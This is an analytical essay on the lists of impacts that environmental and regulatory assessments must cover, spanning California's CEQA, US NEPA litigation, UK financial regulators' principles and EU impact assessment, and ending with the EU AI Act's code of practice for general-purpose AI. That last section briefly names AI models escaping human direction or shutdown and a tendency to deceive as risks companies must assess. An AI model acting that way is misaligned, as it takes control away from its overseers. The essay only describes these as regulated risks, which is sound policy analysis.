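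### A proposal for a shorter, exclusive list

*Reforming CEQA Part 4*, from a May 2026 series on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, proposes that the legislature replace the open-ended form with an exclusive list of twelve categories, including air quality, water, noise, hazardous materials, climate change and environmental justice. Effects outside those categories would no longer count. The post lists seven topics that the change would remove.

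| Topic to drop | What the current form asks about | Specific reason in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Scenic views, visual character, glare | Causes complicated disputes over method |
| Land use and planning | Dividing an established community, conflicts with land-use plans | None |
| Population and housing | Unplanned growth, displacement of residents | State housing law covers it |
| Mineral resources | Loss of access to valuable minerals | Only tangentially environmental |
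| Public services | Harm from building new fire stations, schools and similar facilities | Would count as an indirect effect where relevant |
| Recreation | Wear on parks, harm from new facilities | None |
| Utilities | Water supply in dry years, wastewater, solid waste | None |

The aim is more to reduce delay and legal disputes than to free assessors' time for larger hazards, and the post has no figures on how many hours the seven topics take. Dropping a topic could still save a lot of time, because it removes the topic's triggers for a full report as well as a few paragraphs of text. The view would no longer be a reason to require a full report for the hillside apartment block. Opponents also could not sue over effects that have never had their own heading, such as parking and urban decay.

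Some of the discarded questions concern serious matters, however. One is whether a project will have enough water through several dry years, which could decide whether a new town in a dry part of California makes sense. Others concern splitting a community or displacing its residents, which matter a great deal to the people affected. According to the post, other laws or other headings would cover what is important. For each topic left to another law, that depends on whether the law requires someone to examine the particular project before approval.

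Wildfire is neither among the categories to keep nor among the seven to drop. The proposed list does include wildlife and endangered species, separately from biological resources. Agencies could perhaps still study fire as a hazard, since the current form has a question about it under hazards and hazardous materials, and the post describes its list as an initial cut. But under an exclusive list, even an accidental omission would have legal force, and wildfire could easily be a decisive risk in California.

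The proposal would also abolish two of the mandatory findings, on combined effects and on harm to human beings, as too vague. Both are vague, but the finding on human beings is also the present system's best protection against a hazard that fits no checklist heading.

The post acknowledges that environmental review is a backstop against new harms. It replies that a designated state agency could add categories, though not remove those legislators had chosen, and that many new harms fit existing categories. PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, would count as a hazardous material, for example. These replies work well for dangers that regulators have already recognised, but they are less convincing for a hazard peculiar to one site, because no agency would write a statewide category for it before the project went ahead.

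### How the federal duty grew

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. It has no checklist of topics. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, report that Congress added the requirement late in the drafting, hardly debated what the statement should contain, and never discussed whether courts would review it.

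Early statements were short. State highway departments drafted 423 of them between June and August 1971. Most had fewer than 15 pages, and only six had more than 85.

Judges soon began to demand more of agencies. In the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* case against the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal appeals court in Washington held that judges should check closely whether an agency had followed the Act's procedures, but leave most of the weighing of harms to the agency. That year another federal court halted work on the Gillham Dam in Arkansas because the Army Corps of Engineers had not adequately assessed the alternatives. By March 1973 opponents had filed 363 lawsuits under the Act, and courts had issued 51 injunctions ordering work to stop.

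Bennon and Wilson write that courts usually deferred to an agency's conclusions on the subjects it had studied, but were far less forgiving if it had left out an impact or an alternative. Opponents therefore searched draft statements for gaps and raised them in public comments, and agencies tried to study everything to avoid leaving any. People who work on these statements call this "litigation proofing".

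An unpublished dissertation that Bennon and Wilson cite found that the Army Corps of Engineers spent more than twice as much effort on environmental impact statements for controversial projects as on others, and that districts that had been sued worked harder on them than average. In a 2010 study of the Forest Service, officials deciding whether a project needed a full statement often ranked its likely environmental impact below the likelihood of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention. Controversy and danger overlap, since people object to dangerous projects, but the study suggests that officials directed some of their attention towards whoever might sue.

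### Length, duration and lawsuits

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA, has published the main official figures. Its *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 final statements, and its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903.

| Final environmental impact statements | Median or share | Mean |
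|---|---|---|
| Length without appendices, 2013–2018 | 447 pages | 661 pages |
| Length of appendices, 2013–2018 | 423 pages | 1,042 pages |
| No longer than 150 pages, 2013–2018 | About 7% | |
| Time to complete, issued in 2019 | 3.6 years | |
| Time to complete, issued in 2024 | 2.2 years | |
| Finished within two years, issued in 2024 | 41% | |

Regulations had said since 1978 that the text should normally stay under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex proposals. The page counts exaggerate how far agencies exceeded these limits, because they include summaries, public comments and other material that the limits did not cover. When the Council counted only the text that the limits covered, about 19% of 2018 statements were within 150 pages and 51% within 300. It listed possible lawsuits, technical complexity and the needs of several agencies sharing one document as reasons for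 long statements, but did not measure how much each contributed.

Estimates of how often opponents sue depend on what the researcher counts. One estimate in Bennon and Wilson's review is that about one NEPA decision in 450 ends up in federal court, but nearly all NEPA decisions are short exemptions for minor actions. Bennon and Wilson looked at 355 large transport and energy projects that completed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 100 of them (28%), and 89 of those 100 faced a claim under NEPA.

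How often agencies lose is harder to establish. The Council's surveys for 2001 to 2013 recorded an average of 115 new lawsuits and 32 injunctions a year, but an injunction is not the same as a final defeat, and many cases settle. Plaintiffs in district courts won about twice as often under President George W. Bush as under President Obama, and about twice as often in the western states of the Ninth Circuit as elsewhere. An official planning a statement cannot know which judge will read it, and that uncertainty is a reason to study more.

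Solar projects in Bennon and Wilson's data took 2.4 years on average to complete the process, and opponents sued over 64% of them. New highways took 9.6 years, and opponents sued over 26%. Longer study may prevent lawsuits, which is the purpose of litigation proofing. Bennon and Wilson attribute part of the contrast to money. Private solar developers have capital at risk and would rather face a lawsuit than keep revising, whereas public road agencies can keep adding material. The data cover lawsuits and whether projects were built, so they cannot show whether reviewers found any serious harm in the extra seven years spent on highways.

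### Seven County and the limits of 2023

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court tried to weaken the incentive to study everything. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, approved it after preparing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Opponents argued that the Board should have said more about the effects of extra oil drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed.

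The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that the Board did not have to study projects separate from the railway in time or place. Justice Kavanaugh called the Act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. He also complained that a "legislative acorn" had become a "judicial oak". Sidley's *Supreme Court Makes Major Course Correction, Limiting Scope of NEPA Reviews* stresses that the ruling gives agencies discretion over the scope of a review, the source of most of the pressure to study everything.

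A second part of the ruling may matter as much. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court that finds a statement deficient doesn't always have to cancel the project's approval while the agency does more work. Agencies have less reason to worry about leaving something out of a statement if the omission no longer stops construction.

It is uncertain how far lower courts will change. Only five of the eight justices, including Kavanaugh, supported his opinion. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three, thought existing precedent already led to the same result, and the law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about how much is new. The Cato Institute article *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenger. Lower courts kept demanding more study despite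 decades of Supreme Court victories for agencies, although this opinion is much blunter than earlier ones.

The ruling also raises the risk that a review will omit important effects. If the railway led to much more drilling, the largest environmental effects of approving it could fall outside the legally required study. The argument for leaving them out is that other authorities regulate drilling and refining, so the Board would be spending time on harms it could do little to control.

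Congress had already tried to limit the documents directly through the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which amended NEPA to set a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for proposals of extraordinary complexity, not counting citations and appendices. The act also set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend. The median time had already fallen from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021, so the deadline cannot explain most of the improvement. The Council on Environmental Quality said in January 2025 that it was too early to measure the deadline's effect.

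Page limits are easier to evade than deadlines, because an agency can move material into an appendix. A shorter main text might help the official who has to read it and decide, but the assessors' workload could stay the same.

### Whether removing a list restores focus

NEPA's history counts against the simple claim that assessors without a list will concentrate on what matters. The Act had no checklist in either 1971, when most of those highway statements had fewer than 15 pages, or 2018, when a typical statement had several hundred. A checklist therefore can't explain the growth. Likely causes include lawsuits, later regulations, and other environmental laws whose requirements agencies often meet in the same document.

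When courts punish gaps in a review, each successful lawsuit in effect adds an item to an unwritten list. That list could well distract officials from the largest hazards more than California's form does. An official using the form at least knows when a question is closed, and can dismiss it by citing a map. A federal official who has formal discretion but does not know what an opponent will raise has no equivalent way to tell when she has done enough. This is an inference from incentives, and a proper test would compare the hours that assessors in each system spend on their largest hazards.

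*Seven County* may help test whether fear of lawsuits was the main cause of long statements. If it was, statements should now become shorter. Shorter statements alone would not show that agencies had returned their attention to the decisive risks. A researcher would need to find that agencies were doing more work on those risks, and not just less work overall.

*The Risk in Discretion* (Colburn, 2016) suggested a more direct way to make agencies deal with the worst risks first. The president would order them to estimate the size and probability of each possible effect separately, state the uncertainties, and check their predictions afterwards. This resembles the ranking of reactor accidents, and it would be harder for one-off projects with no operating record. But a separate estimate of size would at least make it difficult to overlook a rare disaster because it was labelled "unlikely".

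Defenders of NEPA reply that its critics exaggerate the burden. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, says that by some estimates up to 98% of decisions avoid a full environmental impact statement, and that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. This is a fair correction to the wider debate, but it has little bearing on the large projects where most decisive risks lie.

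They can also point to hazards that came to light only because outsiders could comment on a review. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy prepared an environmental impact statement on the operations of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The draft contained no detailed analysis of a large wildfire. Commenters raised the danger, and the department added an analysis to the final version in January 1999. The laboratory then cleared trees and brush near some buildings holding radioactive material. In May 2000 the Cerro Grande fire burned thousands of acres of the laboratory's land.

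The clearing probably made a release of radiation less likely. A checklist with a wildfire heading might have prompted the analysis sooner, but California's form still had no such heading several years later. An exclusive list without wildfire would have given the department an excuse to ignore the comments. After *Seven County*, a court might well uphold an agency's decision to ignore such comments, although opponents could still argue under *State Farm* that the agency had overlooked an important aspect of the problem. Nobody appears to have counted how many public comments reveal a hazard of this kind and how many only make the statement longer.

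## Regulatory impact assessment in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Regulatory impact assessment examines proposed rules rather than projects such as dams or railways. Britain's financial regulators must consult a written list of considerations every time they make a rule, but the government wants them to apply most of that list only when they write a long-term strategy. European Commission officials check a long list of possible effects and then study the significant ones in depth. Federal officials in the United States, who also assess proposed rules, face an unwritten list that can grow with each lawsuit.

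### What a British financial regulator must do

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. If the FCA wanted lenders to text customers before charging an overdraft fee, it would normally publish the draft rule for comment with a cost-benefit analysis. This analysis would describe the likely costs to lenders and benefits to customers, and estimate them where reasonably possible. The *Explanatory Notes* to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 describe a requirement for the regulators to set up panels on cost-benefit analysis.

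The FCA must separately explain why it thinks the rule is compatible with its legal duties. One of these is to "have regard" to a list of regulatory principles in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy Regulatory Environment* (2025) counts eight of them, which cover roughly these subjects:

- efficient use of the regulator's own resources
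- burdens on firms that are proportionate to the expected benefits
- sustainable growth and the UK's climate and environmental targets
- consumers' responsibility for their own decisions
- senior managers' responsibility for their firms' compliance
- differences between the businesses that the regulator oversees
- publication of information about firms
- openness in the regulator's own work

A duty to have regard to something is weaker than an objective. As investment minister, Stockwood (2026) explained in *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, a letter to two members of the House of Lords, that the regulators must advance their objectives but need only consider the principles. The FCA could still adopt the overdraft rule if it protected customers well but fitted one of the principles badly.

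Most of the eight principles limit how a regulator pursues its objectives, and few describe a hazard. Climate change is the clearest exception, because floods and subsidence can threaten insurers and mortgage lenders directly. The danger that customers will lose their savings, or that a bank will collapse, comes mainly under the objectives themselves, which apply to every rule. The British list is therefore a better test of whether secondary considerations take time from the main analysis than of whether assessors overlook decisive risks.

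The regulators must also have regard to the Treasury's "remit letters", which make recommendations on economic policy, and to principles of good regulation in a 2006 Act and its accompanying code. Some of these duties overlap. According to HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy Regulatory Environment* (2026), the regulators must consider each principle and recommendation individually, and document the analysis, whenever they carry out a general function. American judges required similarly separate treatment in the truck-safety case.

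FCA consultation papers usually include a "compatibility statement" in an annex, often with no more than a short paragraph on each principle. The cost-benefit analysis is typically much longer. Length is a poor guide to effort, however, because a single sentence may follow hours of discussion or none.

The Treasury published no figures for the hours involved, but a hypothetical example illustrates how the saving depends on the time each analysis takes. A regulator that makes 50 rule changes a year and assesses each against the eight principles must produce 400 analyses. At two hours each, they would take 800 hours, or about half of one employee's working year. They would occupy ten employees only if each analysis took a full working week. The FCA employs several thousand people, so the analyses probably divert little of its resources unless they take far more work than the finished paragraphs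 suggest. Remit letters would add to the total, and the work could also delay rules if lawyers and senior managers have to check every paragraph first.

### The Treasury's proposal

In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that the FCA and PRA should consider the principles and the remit letters when writing a long-term strategy, but should no longer have to consider them in day-to-day decisions. It argued that the existing duty was a disproportionate burden that made the regulators less agile, which is a claim about resource dilution. It also argued that the information produced under the duty could be too detailed to help readers judge the regulators' overall performance. The UK Supreme Court gave a similar warning in the Heathrow case.

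HM Treasury confirmed the plan in its May 2026 response. Each regulator would publish a strategy at least every five years, setting out its priorities and having regard to all eight principles. Its annual report would describe progress against the strategy, but would no longer have to cover how the regulator had considered the principles. If the Treasury issued a new remit letter with further recommendations, the regulator would have to update the strategy or explain why no change was needed.

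The FCA's first strategy-level review might be some way off. The FCA had already published a voluntary strategy in 2025 for the years to 2030, and the Treasury said it would work with the regulator to meet the new requirements without issuing another. If that succeeds, the FCA might not write a new strategy under the duty until about 2030, unless a remit letter prompts a revision.

The Treasury received 43 responses to its consultation, 36 of them from firms and trade bodies. Almost all of those who commented on shorter deadlines for licensing decisions supported them. Opinion on the principles was more divided. Of those who answered, 38% supported them, 35% broadly supported them but had concerns, and 26% opposed them. These percentages are consistent with 34 answers, nine of them opposed. If so, at least two of the opponents were firms or trade bodies, since only seven responses came from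 outside the industry.

Some respondents feared that regulators would ignore the everyday effects of their decisions and that outsiders would find those decisions harder to scrutinise. Charities and advocacy groups were prominent among those who said the change could weaken consumer protection. Others wanted the Treasury to go further and cut the number of principles so that regulators could concentrate on growth.

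The Treasury replied that consumer protection was safe because it is one of the FCA's objectives, which the reform does not change. It also pointed to parliamentary scrutiny, judicial review and the regulators' advisory panels. The point about objectives is good, but judicial review would probably offer less protection than before. Under the distinction drawn in the Heathrow case, most of the principles would change from considerations a regulator must take into account when making a rule to ones it may take into account, so a challenger would have to show that leaving one out was irrational.

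Stockwood wrote in his letter that the government was removing burdensome requirements "where there is limited evidence they impact outcomes". He cited no study, and limited evidence of an effect is only weak evidence that there is none, especially if nobody has looked. The Treasury examined how often people open the regulators' published documents and concluded that some highly prescriptive reports are seldom read. This is useful evidence about readership, but a duty to write something down may also make an official think before deciding, and download figures don't measure that benefit.

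### Objections in Parliament

The government put the plan into the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which entered the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Delivering The Leeds Reforms (And More)* (2026). Clause 16 contains the duty to write strategies, and clause 17 removes the duty to consider the principles at other times. Professional Adviser's *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability* (2026) reports that a Lords committee warned the minister in an open letter that the bill could make the regulators' accountability to Parliament redundant.

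Baroness Noakes, a Conservative, agreed that the principles needed an overhaul but objected to "neutering" them. In a speech published in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, she argued that proportionality should be a regulator's main concern when it designs a new burden, whereas strategies tend to be "high-level abstractions".

Her objection points to a difficulty with moving a whole list to the strategy stage. A regulator can probably decide once every five years how to use its own staff efficiently, but it cannot decide in advance whether the text message before an overdraft fee is worth the cost, because that depends on how many customers would avoid the fee and how much lenders would spend on new software. The cost-benefit analysis would still cover much of this, but it might not show that a cost trivial for a large bank would be heavy for a small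 credit union.

In the 29 June debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), Baroness Northover complained that clause 17 would remove explicit references to sustainable growth and to the country's climate and environmental targets. She described climate change as a present risk to the financial system. Insurers had paid £307 million in subsidence claims for 2025, the highest annual figure on record, and home insurers had paid out more in claims than they received in premiums over the five years to 2024.

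The government answers that regulators would still consider climate when writing their strategies. This may be enough for a hazard that affects the whole sector and changes slowly. It is less reassuring for a particular rule, such as one on how much capital an insurer must hold against flood losses. Climate could be decisive there, but the official drafting the rule would have no separate duty to mention it. A competent official ought to consider floods anyway, because the PRA's objective of keeping insurers sound would still apply, but Northover worried that regulators often fall short of what they ought to do.

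### A compromise with two tiers

UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes amendments that Lord Pitt-Watson tabled in September, apparently for the government, as a partial retreat. The regulators would still have to consider two of the eight principles, proportionate burdens and differences between businesses, whenever they carry out their general functions. The second principle would expand to cover differences in firms' ability to comply, for example because of their size. The FCA would have to explain how each draft rule it published fitted these two principles. The other six would apply only to the strategy.

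| Stage | Current law | Bill as introduced | With Pitt-Watson's amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a rule | All eight principles | None | Two, on proportionality |
| Writing a long-term strategy | No strategy required | All eight | All eight |

The amended scheme would be a kind of tiered list, but Parliament would choose the tiers in advance instead of the regulator choosing them for each rule. This makes the choice harder to manipulate but also less responsive to the facts. For a rule on flood losses, an official could choose to consider climate but could not make it a first-tier legal duty. Both principles kept for everyday decisions mainly protect firms from excessive regulation. The government can reasonably reply that consumers already have the stronger protection of an objective, but it has no equivalent reply for the climate targets.

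Other peers wanted a longer list. Northover, Baroness Hayman and the Bishop of Manchester proposed keeping all eight principles and adding a ninth, on the risks that climate change poses to financial stability. Lord Holmes proposed three more, on risk-based supervision, innovation and evidence. A group that included Baroness Neville-Rolfe wanted a new duty towards small and medium-sized businesses, with six matters for regulators to consider. The government also planned to add a consideration about payment systems to the FCA's list. A bill intended to lighten these duties attracted several proposals to add to them, which suggests how such lists grow. The member who proposes an item can defend it on its merits, but someone else has to spend time on it.

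Baroness Bowles's amendments dealt with the quality of the reasoning. They would require the strategies to identify major trade-offs between a regulator's objectives and explain how it expected to balance them. They would also require the annual reports to explain how the regulator decided which principles were relevant, with examples of how it had applied them. Examples could take less work than an entry on every principle for every rule, and be more informative, provided the regulator did not choose only its best work. Noakes had suggested in June that the Treasury review the principles within a year of the Act taking effect, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27* (2026).

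None of this was law by late November. The Lords finished the report stage, their second round of detailed amendments, on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026). UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House of Commons on 15 September and was still there on 27 November, apparently at committee stage. Peers do not seem to have formally voted on clause 17. The five votes on the first day of the report stage were on other subjects, and UK Parliament records that the first vote on 9 September was on an amendment later in the running order than clause 17. The Lords usually accept a minister's amendments without a vote, so Pitt-Watson's version probably went through, but the Commons can still change it.

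If the bill becomes law, FCA consultation papers will probably get a little shorter. As with American environmental statements, though, length alone will not show whether staff are paying more attention to the largest risk. They might use the time saved to issue rules faster, which is one of the government's aims, or the regulator might employ fewer people. A researcher could compare cost-benefit analyses from before and after the change to see whether the later ones examined the largest cost or harm in more depth. It would take longer to find out whether the later rules worked better.

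### How the European Commission screens impacts

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, starts from a much longer list but does not require a separate analysis of every item. Its *Better Regulation Toolbox*, a manual for officials revised in 2023, lists economic, social and environmental impacts, and effects on fundamental rights. Officials considering a ban on a flame retardant used in sofas, for example, would work through roughly three steps.

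They would first go through the catalogue and note every effect the ban might have, intended or not. The ban might reduce exposure to a toxic chemical, raise the price of furniture, hurt a few small manufacturers and make house fires more dangerous. Most other headings in the catalogue would take only a moment.

The officials would then select the significant impacts. The manual tells them to consider how closely an impact relates to the way the measure is supposed to work, its absolute size, its size for particular groups, and its importance to the Commission's general policy aims. The small manufacturers' losses could qualify under the third test even if they were tiny compared with the European economy. The fourth test is less closely tied to harm, because an effect can pass it by being politically important even if it is minor in the case at hand.

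In the last step, officials analyse the selected impacts in depth for each policy option, quantify them where possible, and explain their choices in the report. They would compare the ban with alternatives such as a warning label or a limit on concentration.

This is close to a tiered list, and the sofa case shows how officials could misjudge a large hazard in the brief look. Officials who want to reduce toxic exposure may treat fire as a side issue, and the first test, which covers how the measure is supposed to work, could encourage that mistake. Yet extra deaths in house fires might account for most of the harm the ban could do. A catalogue heading on public safety makes it more likely that someone will raise the question, but they may still give it too little weight.

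The Commission must assess some checklist items whatever the result of the screening. The European Climate Law of 2021 requires it to assess whether each legislative proposal is consistent with the EU's climate targets, and to include that assessment in any impact assessment it prepares. For a proposal on chemicals in furniture, the climate assessment should take only a few lines.

### What the EU's reviewers found

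Since 2015 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the European Commission made up of officials and outside recruits, has reviewed draft impact assessments. If it gives a negative opinion, the department normally has to revise and resubmit the draft. The Board has returned a substantial share of first drafts. It often objects that the problem is poorly defined, the range of options is too narrow or the evidence for the estimates is thin.

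These complaints suggest that screening does not guarantee good analysis of what remains. However, they are evidence about documents, and the number of rejections is hard to interpret because a fall could mean either that departments were writing better assessments or that the Board had become more lenient. The Board can notice that a report deals badly with fire risk, but it would need some knowledge of flame retardants to notice that the report had left fire out.

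The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, concluded in its 2010 report *Impact Assessments in the EU Institutions* that the assessments had helped the Commission prepare its proposals. It also found weaknesses in how they quantified impacts and in how they dealt with the implementation and enforcement of new laws. Enforcement can easily decide the outcome, since a ban on a chemical used in sofas achieves little if nobody tests imported ones. The auditors examined documents and how officials used them, which comes closer to measuring attention than counting pages does, but they did not measure whether the resulting laws caused less harm.

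In a 2020 review of EU law-making, the auditors said a more basic challenge was to ensure that impact assessments, consultations and evaluations adequately cover the Commission's proposals. The Commission can propose a law without an impact assessment, for instance when it considers the matter urgent, and a list of impacts to check gives no protection in those cases.

The Commission also evaluates some laws after they have been in force for several years, and those evaluations could provide a better test of the screening. A researcher could list each law's largest actual effects and count those that officials had marked as insignificant or never mentioned. Neither the Board nor the auditors appear to have published such a count.

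## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, companies screen their own models for serious risks, and what they find can delay a valuable launch. This gives them a conflict of interest that European Commission officials don't have when they screen a draft law, because the officials have no product to sell. That conflict helps explain why companies, campaigners and legislators argued so hard in 2025 over which risks a company must always examine.

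### The legal duty and the code

Part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. The strictest rules in this part apply to models "with systemic risk". According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

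The Act defines a systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through products that other companies build on the model.

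This definition describes kinds of harm without naming particular hazards, so a company could not tell from it whether it had to check if its model could help with biological weapons, for example. A code of practice fills that gap. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, chose independent experts to chair the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out the duties on systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

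Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with Article 55, although following the code is not conclusive proof. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The legal duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

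### From six risks to four

The chairs published three drafts before the final text, and the list of risks changed each time.

| Version | Main list | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six types: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Further types that a company could add |
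| Second draft, December 2024 | A main tier | An additional tier |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four required risks | A list "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four specified risks | Five broad types of harm that a company must search for further risks |

Two of the original six risks are no longer on the main list. In the final text, the automation of AI research appears as one possible route to loss of control. Discrimination, which the March 2025 draft had made optional, is among about a dozen examples that companies must draw on when they search for further risks. Other examples include privacy, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

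The wording of the duty also changed. Under the March draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), companies would commit to "selecting and further characterising" systemic risks that were significant enough to deserve more work. Under the July text, they commit to "identifying" the systemic risks that stem from the model. The new verb suggests that these risks exist whether or not the company wants to look at them, rather than that the company chooses which risks count. The practical difference depends on the procedure that follows.

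### How a company identifies its risks

Four risks go on every company's list whatever else it finds.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or making an attack or accident much worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
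| Cyber offence | Enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling people to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The company must also look for other risks. Suppose it has trained a model that holds long spoken conversations and remembers its users for months. Its staff first list the risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider general research, what they know about this model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. If users of earlier products had become emotionally dependent on them, the list should include risks to public mental health.

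Next, the staff ask whether each risk on the list grows with the model's capabilities or with the number of users, how fast it could materialise, whether it could set off other harms and how hard it would be to reverse. They also look for its causes. The code lists 37 possible causes, including a model's ability to persuade, a tendency to deceive, weak human oversight and a large user base.

They then decide whether the risk meets the Act's definition. If emotional dependence does, it joins the four specified risks. Otherwise, the company has no further duty under the code to study it.

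For each risk that remains, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers background information, tests the model, works out the routes to harm, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and monitors the model after release. The estimates resemble what Colburn proposed for American agencies, but a company may combine them into a single word such as "moderate", which could hide a rare but severe harm.

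Finally, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Ginsberg complained that Canadian ministers could consider a factor and then approve a project anyway. The code addresses this more directly than Canadian law does, because a signatory agrees to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. However, each company sets its own standard of acceptability. It must justify the standard and include a safety margin, but the code sets no common limit.

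### The decision to drop a risk

The company has the most discretion when it decides whether a risk it has identified is systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and many familiar harms are not. For example, an old and fairly weak model can rank job applicants unfairly, so a company could argue that discrimination falls outside the definition, even if its new model screens applicants for thousands of employers. A critic could reply that a more capable model reaches more employers and makes decisions that people used to make. The code partly supports this reply because it treats wide reach as a sign of systemic risk, but it lists reach as a contributing characteristic and the link to advanced capabilities as an essential one.

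In its report to the AI Office, the company must describe how it searched for risks, but the code does not expressly require the report to give a reason for every risk the company dropped. The company must also keep track of the key decisions in its assessment, and the AI Office can ask for them. The AI Office can therefore find an omission by asking, but the public probably cannot.

Several other duties could expose a hazard that the company missed. Its tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. After release, it normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and it usually can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could serve the same role as the public commenters in the Los Alamos wildfire review, but later in the process, because their access begins only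 when the model is on the market.

### The case against optional risks

Civil society groups strongly criticized the March 2025 draft, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. They argued that if assessing risks to rights and democracy were optional, a company could choose which risks to consider instead of having to find out which ones its model posed.

The Act gives them good support. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and society alongside safety and security. Recital 110, which explains the purpose of the rules, refers to bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy as well as weapons and loss of control. Legislators agreed on that text after long negotiations, and a voluntary code written by experts has no authority to narrow it. Oliver and her colleagues accepted part of this point in the March draft, which states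 that a company remains responsible for systemic risks even where the code has no specific commitment on them. But a company that had followed the code could easily have cited it when asked why it had not looked at discrimination.

The fault-tree experiments, in which people gave too little weight to branches missing from the tree, also support the critics. A list of four risks, with any others left optional, could have the same effect on a safety team. The effect might be stronger in a company, because a team that finds a fifth serious risk creates work for itself and perhaps delays its colleagues. TEPCO's managers had a similar reason to doubt a calculation, because accepting it would have meant building expensive sea defences.

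This argument is strongest for hazards that nobody has yet studied, and weaker for discrimination, which researchers and regulators know well and other laws already cover. The Act separately requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for those assessments, which will become compulsory on 2 December 2027. An employer may be better placed than the model's developer to see how a hiring tool treats applicants, but it cannot see a bias that appears only across many employers using the same model.

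### The case for a short required list

The chairs' opening statement in March described the work on the draft mainly as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying, and did not specifically discuss the list of risks. The drafting principles that follow the statement could be used to defend the list. Under these principles, requirements should be suitable and necessary for their purpose without being excessively burdensome, stricter for higher tiers of risk and for uncertain risks of severe harm, and specific enough for a company to know how to meet them.

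These principles favour hazards like biological weapons, where the possible harm is extreme and a test can measure something fairly definite, such as whether the model helps a novice with a difficult step. A duty to assess "risks to society as a whole" is much harder to turn into a test. The chairs also had to take account of international approaches. Governments and AI safety institutes had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so European companies could share methods with evaluators elsewhere.

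*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unattributed industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes the most detailed argument about resources. It warns that complex provisions going beyond the Act would draw on "finite risk management resources" without clear benefits. This is almost word for word the argument about resource dilution, but the paper gives no figures for hours, staff or costs.

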